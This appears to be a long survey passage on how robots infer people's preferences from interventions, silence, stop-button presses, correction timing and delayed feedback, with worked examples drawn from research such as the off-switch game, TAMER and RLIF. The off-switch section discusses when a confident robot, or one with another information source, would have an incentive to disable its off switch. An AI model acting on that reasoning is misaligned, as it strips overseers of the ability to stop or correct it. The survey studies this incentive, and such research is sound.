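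An alarmed person is often reacting to what the robot has just done, so the assumption that people stop a robot only to get the better of two futures also fails. Perhaps they couldn't react sooner, or they want to make sure it doesn't happen again. The stop is then closer to blame. If the person had expected the detour, blaming the robot amounts to choosing the detour over the rug route, and the ratio is 3.7 in favor of the person minding.

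The same button press can therefore have a ratio of 0.003, 1 or 3.7. The robot can avoid the worst error without settling which interpretation is right. If it puts a 10 percent probability on blame and 90 percent on a forward-looking choice that leaves it on the rug, averaging the likelihoods gives a ratio of 0.74. At 20 percent, the ratio is 1.3, and the stop correctly counts as evidence that the person minds the rug. Even a small chance of another motive has a large effect on the ratio, because a purely forward-looking person who minded the rug would almost never stop the robot at that point.

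### The off-switch game

In these examples, the robot can't prevent anyone from pressing the button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot that could disable its off switch would have any reason to leave it working.

In the off-switch game, the robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Because the robot announces the action before doing anything, a refusal can only be about what lies ahead, whereas a late stop could also be a reaction to what the robot has already done.

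A perfectly rational person permits the action if U is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. From permission, the robot learns that the action does no harm on balance, and from refusal, that it does. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

whereas the better of the other two options is worth

max(E[U], 0)

If the robot waits, the person picks the better outcome for each value of U. If it doesn't, it has to pick one outcome for all values of U, so it can never do better on average than by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

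For the rug robot, U is −4 or 2 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 1, since the person allows the crossing only when it is worth 2. If the robot is 90 percent sure that the person doesn't mind, acting at once is worth 1.4 and waiting is worth 1.8. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot grows more confident, but with a rational person it never becomes negative.

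The argument works only if the person's answer is related to U. If lightning switched the robot off with some fixed probability, waiting would be worth a weighted average of U and 0, which on average is no better than the best single option. The same is true if the robot models the person as part of its environment that responds at random.

People also make mistakes, which weakens the case for waiting. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the other way round, so that 0 means perfectly rational.) Someone who doesn't mind the rug being crossed then wrongly refuses with probability 0.119, and someone who minds wrongly permits it with probability 0.018. If the robot assigns a 90 percent probability to the person not minding, waiting now has an expected value of 1.58, still more than the 1.4 from acting at once. But above about 94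 percent, crossing without permission has the higher expected value, even though the robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person.

Sometimes it seems right for a robot not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler would be unlikely to recognise a real problem. But a robot that was very confident in a badly wrong estimate of U would reach the same conclusion.

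For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the exact trade-off:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the best alternative. π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. The first term is therefore large when the robot is uncertain and the person's answers follow U closely. C is the event that the person overrides what the robot would have done alone, and the second term is what the robot would lose if those overrides were random. If the robot is certain, σ is 0 and only the loss remains, so it has no reason to wait for anyone who might overrule it by mistake.

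Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether more uncertainty is always better by giving the robot a noisy observation of U and varying how much uncertainty it was programmed to have. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Beyond that point, its usefulness fell. It fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, because the robot got worse at picking which one to propose.

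*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the model as a game in which Nature first draws the value of the action and only the person sees it. The original model covers a single decision, in which the person's answer is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had another source, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn U there, and then decide whether to act. In a longer task, the robot's reason to leave the switch working would therefore depend on what else it could observe.

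### Silence as a teaching habit

A person who has only an off button can only object, so it makes sense to treat their silence as some degree of approval. If the person can also praise the assistant, silence might mean disapproval. Many dog trainers give a treat for the right behavior and nothing for the wrong one, so a dog that took silence for approval would learn the wrong behavior.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, proposed a way to handle both habits in 2014. They expanded on it a year later in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), which added further user studies. In their model, the trainer has a correct action in mind for each situation. After the assistant acts, the trainer judges whether the action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. If they judge it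 correct, they stay silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praise it. If they judge it incorrect, they stay silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise scold. The probabilities of silence are then

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly praises might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then has probability 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one, so it is evidence of about 6 to 1 that the action was wrong. For a trainer who mostly scolds, the two values of μ are swapped, and silence is evidence of about 6 to 1 that the action was right. If the two values of μ are equal, the ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence either way. Praise has a ratio of (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 to 1, for all of these trainers, because the factor containing μ₊ cancels. Like inattention, a habit of withholding feedback changes what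 silence means but not what the trainer's explicit feedback means.

To find out which habits people have, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train an animated dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the incorrect ones.

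In 125 of 227 sessions training a cartoon dog, trainers usually rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes. In 93 they usually responded to both, in 6 they mostly punished mistakes and ignored correct actions, and in 3 they rarely responded at all. Silence therefore meant disapproval much more often than approval. But the researchers had recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training communities. When workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, trained the same dog, they responded often to both kinds of action in 85 percent of sessions, so their silence meant little. An assistant that learned one group's usual habit would be wrong about the other group.

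The assistant can instead learn the individual trainer's habit. Once explicit praise has established the right response to a rat on the left, the assistant can count how often the trainer is silent after that response and after others. It then uses the habit to interpret silence in situations where it doesn't yet know the right response. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm treats μ₊ and μ₋ as unknowns, considers all their possible values, and alternates between estimating the habit and estimating the correct actions.

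In a study with 43 volunteers, of whom 26 finished training at least one dog, this algorithm learned the fully correct behavior in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version that ignored silence. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the responses right. The benefit appeared only later, which makes sense because the assistant first needs explicit feedback to identify the habit. In an earlier study, the version that ignored silence reached fully correct behavior in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two algorithms that treat feedback as numbers to maximize. Because this version ignored silence, its advantage must come from how it used the praise and punishment.

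Simulated trainers made it possible to test what happens when the assistant assumes the wrong habit. In a grid with 192 candidate behaviors, Loftin and colleagues measured the average number of steps before the assistant identified the right one:

| Trainer's habit | Assistant knows the habit | Assistant infers it | Assistant ignores silence | Assistant assumes the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
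| Mostly rewards | 65 | 69 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 51 | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time, but misreading it usually prevented learning. When the assistant knew the trainers' habits, those who mostly rewarded needed to give 51 pieces of explicit feedback, while those who mostly punished needed to give only about 11. As the assistant improved, these trainers had less to punish, and their growing silence confirmed that it was acting correctly.

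The model assumes that a trainer's habit doesn't change, which was true of most people. In the first volunteer study, about 85 percent of sessions had the same classification in both halves. Some trainers changed their habit deliberately. One said they had rewarded every correct response at first and only some later, while always ignoring mistakes. Silence after a correct response became more common as the dog improved, so an assistant that still took silence to mean a mistake would have become less certain of what it had already learned.

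A language model that interprets feedback also needs a convention for what the absence of a reaction means. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) prompts its model to treat simply moving on to the next stage as positive feedback, but to lean towards negative when a reply sounds neutral.

### Silence as "good enough"

Under both the Boltzmann model and the model of teaching habits, silence can be strong evidence. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues tried a weaker interpretation on a small self-driving car. A person watches the car, takes over when its driving becomes unacceptable, and then hands back control. As long as the person leaves the car alone, the researchers assume only that its actions are good enough. The person might have driven differently, but didn't think the difference was worth intervening over.

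The car learns a cost for each action in each situation, and every intervention constrains these costs. Actions from the period of silence must have costs below a fixed threshold. Actions from just before the takeover must have costs above it, since the car was evidently getting into trouble. During the takeover, the person's action must cost less than any alternative in the same situation. The car then adjusts its cost estimates to violate these constraints as little as possible, drives again, and adds the new data to the old.

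Spencer and colleagues compared this with a method that learns only from what the person does during takeovers. In simulation, using the silence as well led to better driving with less data. Results were mixed on a real car learning a sharp right turn. The method that used silence needed 311 samples of human driving before it consistently avoided collisions, while the takeover-only method needed 223. But the takeover-only car ended up weaving from side to side, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the other car and 0.0114 for the human driver. People usually take over to swerve away from something, so a car that learns only from takeovers gets many examples of swerving and misses the ordinary, smooth driving in the silent periods, when nobody needed to correct it.

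How much silence reveals depends on the person's threshold for intervening. Spencer and colleagues varied this threshold in a simulated supervisor. A supervisor who intervened too readily kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and one who almost never intervened gave it too little feedback to learn. The supervisor on the real car was told to be as consistent as possible. Spencer and colleagues acknowledged that supervision still requires alertness, and they left less consistent supervisors to a later study.

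Labelling the steps before a takeover as bad is a backward-looking interpretation, which suits the late stop on the rug. If the robot labels the last two steps as bad, a stop after step four counts against steps three and four, both of which were on the rug. But the same rule gives the wrong result for a stop after step two, because both steps were on bare floor and the person was looking ahead. Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps as bad, about three metres of driving, because their car planned that far ahead and was usually already committed to a bad path by then. They considered this more important than the driver's reaction time, which was usually much shorter. A household robot with a different planner would need a different window.

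Later work suggests people also intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled. Silence from such a person means the robot is making progress, and a takeover may mean only that it is stuck. The person's actions were better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the case. Because a rule that always ranks the person's action above the alternatives would have been wrong fairly often, *Q-OIL* treats corrections as soft guidance.

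A person may also stay silent because they trust the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, Sirius, that uses takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot. In *UniIntervene++* itself, a separate learned agent decides when to intervene, and the person is a safety backstop. The person's silence would presumably reveal less then, since the agent may already have dealt with whatever would have made them react.

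Even a perfectly attentive and consistent supervisor's feedback may not fully specify the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies robots whose only feedback is emergency stops, and it drops the assumption that avoiding stops is enough to identify the right behavior. On the rug, for example, a robot that never leaves its starting point gives nobody a reason to press "off", but it never reaches the goal.

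## What the moment of an intervention reveals

With only two options at each moment, the off-button model couldn't represent a person who means to stop the robot a little later. A model of when people first intervene can. It borrows from survival analysis, the study of lifespans and what influences them, which *survAIval* (2023) describes in terms of two functions. Applied to interventions, the hazard h(t) is the probability that the person intervenes at step t if they haven't done so before. The survival function is the probability that they haven't intervened by step t. To intervene first at step t, a person has to let every earlier step pass and then act, so

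P(t | goal) = h(t) × (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1))

The hazard at each step is the probability that the person intervenes then, given that they haven't already. It depends on the person's goal, because a movement towards one goal may be a movement away from another. Given the hazards for each candidate goal, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the odds of the goals from when the person intervened. The calculation includes a factor for each earlier step at which they did not intervene.

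Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup to a table with two trays, A and B, and the person wants the cup on one of them. For the first two steps, the arm's path suits both trays. From step 3, it veers towards A and away from B. While the arm is on course for the tray the person wants, the hazard is 0.05 rather than zero, because people sometimes grab an arm for no good reason. When it is off course, the hazard is 0.4.

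| First intervention | Probability if the person wants A | Probability if the person wants B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| At step 3 | 0.045 | 0.361 | 8.0 |
| At step 4 | 0.043 | 0.217 | 5.1 |
| At step 6 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 2.0 |
| At step 8 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.8 |
| None in eight steps | 0.663 | 0.042 | 0.06 |

An intervention at step 4 favours B by about 5 to 1, which moves even odds to a probability of 0.83. One at step 1 says nothing about the tray, because the arm hasn't yet done anything that would bother one kind of person more than the other. (Statisticians call the case in the last row censored. The task ended first, so nobody knows when the person would have intervened.)

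The ratio for step 8 looks odd. The arm has been heading for A for six steps when somebody grabs it, yet in the model this is slight evidence that they want A. A person who wanted B would almost certainly have acted sooner, so this is probably one of the pointless grabs.

That conclusion depends on the hazard jumping to 0.4 as soon as the arm veers, but some people wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot exploring an area, and one participant made it a rule to give the robot some time to sort out a problem before stepping in. If the person with the trays waits two steps, so that the hazard rises only at step 5, then an intervention at step 4 is not evidence either way, and one at step 8 favours B by 2 to 1. The assistant therefore needs to know how the hazard changes over time, which it can most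 obviously learn by watching people.

### Inferring the goal from a correction

Wang and colleagues learned the timing from data they had collected in an earlier experiment, in which each participant spent an hour supervising a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. The researchers had planned many of the arm's movements to fail, by aiming at a hole of the wrong colour or by missing the holes. Participants could grab the gripper at any time and guide it. They believed the arm was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but it was following a script and everybody got the full bonus. The data cover 120 participants, 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections, counting only the first correction in each episode.

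For every time step and every candidate goal, the researchers computed seven features of the arm's motion. Three compare the motion with what a person might expect: how well its direction matches a smooth, natural path to the goal, how far the arm is from the next point on that path, and how well the direction matches a straight line to the goal. The other four are the steadiness of the direction, the motion's legibility (how clearly the motion so far gives away the goal), the remaining distance, and a measure of whether the last step made the whole path less efficient. This last feature stands in for the Boltzmann model.

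A neural network maps the sequence of features to cumulative probabilities, which determine P(t | goal). Dividing P(t | goal) by the probability of no earlier correction would give the hazard. One weakness is that the cumulative probability can fall from one step to the next. P(t | goal) is then negative, and the researchers set it to zero.

The network given all seven features was better at predicting which movements people would correct than a network given only the Boltzmann feature. It was also better at predicting when people would make the correction, except when the data contained only the earlier corrections. Leaving out the Boltzmann feature made the predictions worse, so people seem to care about efficiency, among other things. Leaving out the distance to the goal mostly improved them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to how the arm moves than to how far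 it has left to go, though an uninformative input can also worsen a network's predictions for reasons that have little to do with people. They also conclude that people judge the motion's history as well as its current state. That seems plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it because both networks received the whole sequence.

The researchers then compared three ways of inferring the goal:

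- The WHEN model uses only the moment of the correction and starts from equal odds on all positions in a 40 by 60 centimetre area.
- The WHERE model uses only space. From the point where the person grabs the gripper and the velocity of their first push, it predicts where they will let go, and then asks how probable that release point would be for each goal.
- The COMBINED model multiplies the two likelihoods, after raising each to a power.

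P(goal | moment, grasp) ∝ P(moment | goal, path)^0.8 × P(predicted release point | goal)^0.2

Multiplying assumes that once the goal and the path are known, the time of the correction doesn't help predict where the person grabs the gripper. Wang and colleagues checked this and found correlations below 0.1 between the time and the horizontal grasp position. But the correlation could be near zero even if time predicts distance from the goal quite well, for example if late corrections come closer to the goal but equally often from its left and its right.

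The timing helped in some tests. When the researchers included only corrections that came before 70, 80 or 90 percent of the path was complete, the COMBINED model's beliefs about the goal were closer to the truth than those of either other model. When they included the latest corrections as well, the COMBINED model did worse than the WHERE model. When they replaced the predicted release point with the real one, adding the timing never improved on the WHERE model.

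Timing added little, mainly because the arm's position already indicated the goal. Many participants grabbed the arm only when it was nearly at a hole, so the grasp point alone showed roughly which hole they meant. Little of the path was left by then, so the timing model also had little information to use. The release point is an even better indicator, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

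This explains why timing became useless, but useless evidence shouldn't make an inference worse. The inference probably got worse partly because the powers are fixed. A power below 1 weakens evidence, so a spatial likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 shrinks to about 4 to 1 when raised to the power 0.2, while a timing ratio of 5 to 1 raised to the power 0.8 only shrinks to 3.6 to 1. The researchers chose these powers because they worked best on corrections from the first 80 percent of the path, where the grasp point is less informative. For a correction right above the hole, the same powers remove most of the weight from the spatial evidence, which is the better evidence there.

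In this task, the moment when a person intervenes is most informative at the start of the correction, before they have shown the robot where they want it to go. A robot that guesses the goal at that point could help finish the movement. However, the researchers tested their models only on recorded data. They expect timing to matter more in tasks where the end of a correction reveals less about the goal.

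### What the person expects the robot to do

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) starts from why a person corrects a robot, whereas the timing network can predict a correction without explaining it. If a robot were moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, you would probably step in because you would expect it to hit the jar. You would be less likely to step in if the jar were plastic. In both cases you decide before seeing the robot hit anything, so your decision depends on your mental model of the robot, meaning your beliefs about what it will do next.

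In the off-switch game, the robot announced its action and waited for an answer. A robot arm can't do that many times a second, and so in MILE the person decides without seeing the robot's next action. If the person would take action a in state s, they intervene with probability

P(intervene | a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. E averages over the actions a′ that the person thinks the robot might take. The constant c is the effort of intervening, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below x. People therefore tend to intervene when the reward they expect from their own action exceeds the reward they expect from the robot's by more than c.

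Suppose steering around the jar is worth 0, hitting it is worth −4 to someone who treasures it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and c is 1. If both kinds of person expect the robot to hit the jar half the time, they intervene with probabilities Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(−0.5) = 0.31, so the likelihood ratio for treasuring the jar is 2.7. If they think a collision has only a 10 percent chance, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.18, and the ratio is 1.5. If they are sure the robot will miss, both intervene with probability 0.16, and the robot learns nothing about how much the person values the jar. How much an intervention reveals therefore depends on the person's forecast of the robot's behaviour, which the robot can't observe.

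Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person picks actions by the Boltzmann formula with a rationality coefficient of 1. The difference in the value Q between two actions then equals the difference between the log probabilities of the person taking them. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore write the whole model in terms of what the person would do and what the person expects the robot to do, without giving the robot the values Q. They train one neural network for each, on steps with and without interventions, so that together the networks predict when people intervene and which actions they take. The network for the person's own actions then controls the robot.

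In four simulated tasks, this method matched or beat five alternatives that learned from about the same number of interventions. But the simulated supervisors decided when to intervene using the same formula the method uses, which gives it an advantage. The tests with people are better evidence. A real robot arm learned to push an eight-sided block through a tight hole, reaching an 80 percent success rate after four rounds of three supervised attempts. In a study with ten participants, who intervened around 30 to 40 percent of the time, the model predicted interventions better than either a plain neural network or always predicting no intervention.

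Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort c by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, because the logarithms have different scales in different tasks. A robot therefore can't use the model to learn that a particular person is tired or finds the controller awkward. The model also assumes that the person accurately predicts what the robot will do. Participants watched three of the robot's attempts before they started, which would have helped, but the owner of a new household robot might be badly wrong about it for weeks. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation, and also that the model uses only the current state, whereas a person may watch for a while and wait for the robot to fail in a way it can recover from.

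### Single bad actions and stalled progress

*Q-OIL* tests whether people react to the robot's current action at all. Eight participants produced 24 runs with about 200,000 time steps while a simulated robot learned three tasks. To measure how well the robot was doing, the researchers separately trained a near-expert robot for each task and used its estimate of each state's value, V(s), which is the total reward expected from that state under good behaviour.

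They first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action in the same state. The comparison came out almost the same at moments when people intervened and at moments when they didn't. Progress over several steps separated the two much better. People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or dropped. The researchers turned this into a model in which the probability of an intervention is high if

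V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

and low otherwise. Here k is the number of steps over which the person judges progress and δ is the threshold. The best fit was k = 9 and δ = −0.158.

A negative threshold means that the value has to fall, not just stop rising. In tasks that reward only success, the value is roughly 0.99 to the power of the number of steps still needed. A drop from 0.5 to 0.342 over nine steps therefore means that the robot has gone from about 69 steps away from success to about 107, probably because it dropped something. The estimates come from a trained network and may be off, but the fitted rule seems to describe setbacks better than it describes standing still.

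Single actions may have looked so harmless because, by the same arithmetic, one wasted step lowers the value by about 1 percent. A person who reacts to a run of slightly bad actions would produce the same result as one who ignores individual actions and watches the trend, so the distinction matters little for a robot interpreting the intervention.

On held-out data, the progress model identified 61 percent of the interventions, and 17.5 percent of the moments it flagged were actual interventions. For a model based on single bad actions, the figures were 45 and 11 percent, and for random guessing at the human rate, both were 8 percent. If 8 percent is the base rate, people were about 3.8 times as likely to intervene after a setback as at other times, but only about 1.6 times as likely after a single bad action. The corresponding factor in the tray example was 8, so an assistant that used that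 example's hazards would infer too much from each intervention.

The researchers also tested whether the model could replace people in comparisons of learning algorithms. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0), while the rankings from the other two models of intervention matched it less closely.

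Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck if the human ranking is reliable. But that ranking is based on four people, so a small change in one success rate could swap two adjacent algorithms. The match is also weak evidence that the model is accurate at individual moments, since more than four fifths of its alarms were false.

The findings also call for caution because all 200,000 time steps came from just eight people, all experienced in remote control. It is reassuring that the pattern held for every participant and on all three tasks. A bigger worry is that the participants may have been told when to intervene. The paper's appendix says they intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making insufficient progress. If that was also their instruction, the main finding would partly reflect what the researchers asked them to do.

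Even so, progress fits easily into the hazard model, because what counts as progress depends on the person's goal. An arm that veers towards tray A is getting closer to the goal if the person wants A, but further from it if they want B. If the person judges progress over several steps, the hazard for B would rise some time after step 3, much as it does for a person who waits.

### Learning from the moment alone

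In the same data, people often performed poorly after taking over. Nearly a third of the takeovers left the robot further from success, and 83 percent made slower progress than an expert would. This supports the idea that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well, on which Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) had already built a method in *RLIF*. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last second, but it should learn to avoid such situations.

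Their rule is very simple. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. The robot then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can, which means avoiding whatever leads to interventions. It needs no list of goals, no hazards and no model of the person's expectations. (The learning algorithm also passes some of the penalty back to earlier steps.)

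The timing of an intervention is informative only if people are more likely to intervene when the robot is doing badly. In simulations, Luo and colleagues had the supervisor intervene with a high probability, such as 0.95, when it rated its own action better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and with the remaining probability, such as 0.05, otherwise. The supervisor's ability to judge actions was separate from its skill at the task, so it could judge well even if it performed the task poorly. As a control, Luo and colleagues ran the same method with interventions at random moments.

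| Simulated task and the supervisor's own skill | Informative moments | Random moments |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 |
| Two-legged walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 |

The scores are on a scale where 100 is a reference expert. In the first row, timing hardly matters because the supervisor's takeovers already show the robot how to walk. In the second row, the supervisor can barely walk. A robot that learned from this supervisor's well-timed interventions scored about five times as high as the supervisor, while one that learned from randomly timed interventions scored about the same as the supervisor. A method that copied the supervisor's corrections scored 12. Most of the useful information must have come from the timing, since the supervisor's actions contained so little.

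Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the robot's final performance can fall short of the best possible. Apart from a term that grows with the supervisor's margin, the shortfall is at most that of the supervisor's own skill or the standard they judge by, whichever is better. The corresponding bound for copying depends only on the supervisor's skill. Comparing the two bounds doesn't prove that the method wins in every case, but the results in the table are consistent with the comparison. As expected, performance fell when the researchers made the supervisor a worse judge.

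With a person supervising a real robot arm, the method learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 percent of the time after seven rounds.

Other researchers have had worse results with the method. In *Q-OIL*'s tests with four participants, it failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps, and Korkmaz and Bıyık found it unreliable with little data. Both groups were promoting their own methods, but their results are plausible. A −1 indicates only that something was wrong, so a robot needs many of them to learn what. The penalty is also the same whether the person was saving a glass jar, had lost patience or had grabbed the arm by accident. Because the robot learns to avoid interventions, it learns to suit the supervisor's habits as well.

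### Other reasons for intervening early or late

One such habit concerns the robot's reputation. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that later supplied the data for the timing network. The arm's plans were set to succeed 75 percent of the time for half of the participants and 25 percent of the time for the other half. (The 2025 paper reports 60 participants, while the 2026 paper attributes 120 to the same study.) The researchers expected people to trust the competent arm and therefore to correct it later.

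The opposite happened. When the arms took efficient paths, people first corrected the competent one after 13.5 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.3. When the arms exaggerated their movements to make their goals obvious, the averages were 13.6 and 14.8 seconds. A difference of about a second matters here because most corrections came near the end of the movement. With exaggerated movements, people corrected the competent arm with 16 percent of its path left and the incompetent one with only 4 percent left.

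People also failed to correct 11.3 percent of the incompetent arm's failures, compared with 2.8 percent of the competent arm's. They needlessly corrected 2.0 percent of the incompetent arm's successes and 9.8 percent of the competent arm's. These averages imply that people were about 44 times as likely to correct a failure as a success with the incompetent arm, but only about 10 times as likely with the competent arm. As an assistant improves, people will therefore probably interrupt it earlier and with less cause.

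Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue might also contribute, since the incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of each person's 64 trials, compared with 16 for the competent one. Each combination of competence and movement style had only ten people, and the timing analysis treats every trial as independent, which overstates how certain the differences are. Still, the result is some evidence against MILE, in which people who expect good actions from the robot see less reason to intervene, so a good track record should delay interventions.

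Expertise also affects when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while one experienced participant reported stepping in because the robot was navigating inefficiently. A late intervention that is normal for a novice could therefore be surprising from an expert. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) fitted a hazard model to the time people needed to take over from an automated car, and found that the risk of a dangerously slow takeover varied with the driver's characteristics. Those takeovers were mandatory, so their timing reflects reaction speed more than preference.

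Some of these differences do little harm, just as inattention left the ratio for a stop unchanged. If both hazards in the tray example are halved, to 0.025 and 0.2, an intervention at step 3 still favours B by 8 to 1, and one at step 4 favours B by 6.6 to 1 instead of 5.1. Differences that change the two hazards by different factors do more harm. If a nervous person grabs the arm with probability 0.2 while it is on course and 0.4 when it isn't, the ratio at step 4 falls to 1.5. The needless corrections of the competent arm suggest that a good reputation has an effect of this kind. The seven features in the timing network describe only the current movement, so the network cannot account for the arm's earlier successes and failures.

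## Reaction delay and which action a signal refers to

When a person says "good" or "bad", the assistant carries on and may act several more times before the word arrives, whereas a robot stops what it was doing when a person grabs its arm. In Mountain Car, a standard test task, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up momentum, and it picks a new action about every 150 milliseconds. Nobody can respond to one of these actions before the next begins, so the assistant has to work out which one the person meant.

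In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) proposed a way to match delayed feedback to actions, as part of a framework called TAMER. A trainer watches the assistant and presses one key for "good" (+1) and another for "bad" (−1). The assistant learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for taking action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In Tetris, where each action takes more than a second, the assistant can attach a signal to the latest action. In faster tasks, it divides the signal among several recent actions.

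### Dividing a signal among recent actions

TAMER starts from a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an event and the signal about it. Consider an action that began b seconds before the signal and ended e seconds before it. Its share of the credit is the probability that the delay falls between those two times:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b

The shares add up to 1 because the method assumes that each signal is about exactly one action. Knox and Stone expected this assumption to be wrong sometimes, but thought that spreading the credit would limit the resulting error.

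Suppose the robot from the rug example takes one second per step and is on the rug in steps three and four, then on bare floor in step five. The person presses "bad" at the end of step five. Their delay is under one second with probability 0.2, between one and two seconds with probability 0.5, and between two and three seconds with probability 0.3. Step five therefore gets 0.2 of the credit, step four gets 0.5 and step three gets 0.3, so the two rug steps get 80 percent in total. An assistant that assumed a fixed delay of one step would assign all the credit to step four.

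But if the press comes a second later, an assistant that assumes the fixed delay attributes it to step five and infers that the person dislikes the floor. With the delay distribution, step four still gets 0.3 of the credit.

The same shares can be used to update beliefs about θ. Suppose someone who minds the rug calls a rug step "bad" with probability 0.9 and gives any other step a stray "bad" with probability 0.05. Someone who doesn't mind gives only stray signals. The likelihood of a "bad" at a given moment is the average of these probabilities, weighted by credit. At the end of step six it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305 if the person minds and 0.05 if they don't, a ratio of 6.1.

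| "Bad" arrives at the end of | Credit on rug steps | Ratio for "minds", delay distribution | Ratio for "minds", fixed one-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step three | 0.2 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Step four | 0.7 | 12.9 | 18 |
| Step five | 0.8 | 14.6 | 18 |
| Step six | 0.3 | 6.1 | 1 |

With the fixed delay, a complaint that comes slightly early or late is no evidence at all about the rug.

TAMER assigns credit by timing alone, whereas this calculation also uses what the robot was doing. If the person minds the rug, the probability that a "bad" at the end of step six referred to step four is 0.27 / 0.305, or 0.89, although TAMER gives that step only 0.3 of the credit. TAMER doesn't make this revision, so it still gives credit to steps the person didn't mean. If delays really follow this distribution, the step the person meant gets only 0.38 of the credit on average. Assuming a fixed one-step delay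 would give it 0.5 on average, because it would get all of the credit half the time and none otherwise.

What the assistant learns also depends on how it uses the credit. The original algorithm blends the recent actions in proportion to their credit and adjusts the prediction for the blend. For a "bad" at the end of step five, the blend is 0.8 rug and 0.2 floor. Starting from zero and using only this signal, the assistant learns values of about −1.18 for rug steps and −0.29 for floor steps, which give a prediction of −1 for the blend.

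*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network that can learn from images. It also changed the rule so that the assistant compares each recent action's prediction with the signal separately and weights the squared error by that action's credit. In the rug example, repeating the same signal would eventually drive the predictions for both rug and floor to −1, because a small weight slows the change without altering where it ends. The floor's prediction would recover only if the person praised floor steps on other occasions. Warnell and colleagues suggest that their rule better reflects feedback about individual actions, but they didn't test it separately from their other changes.

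### How long people take

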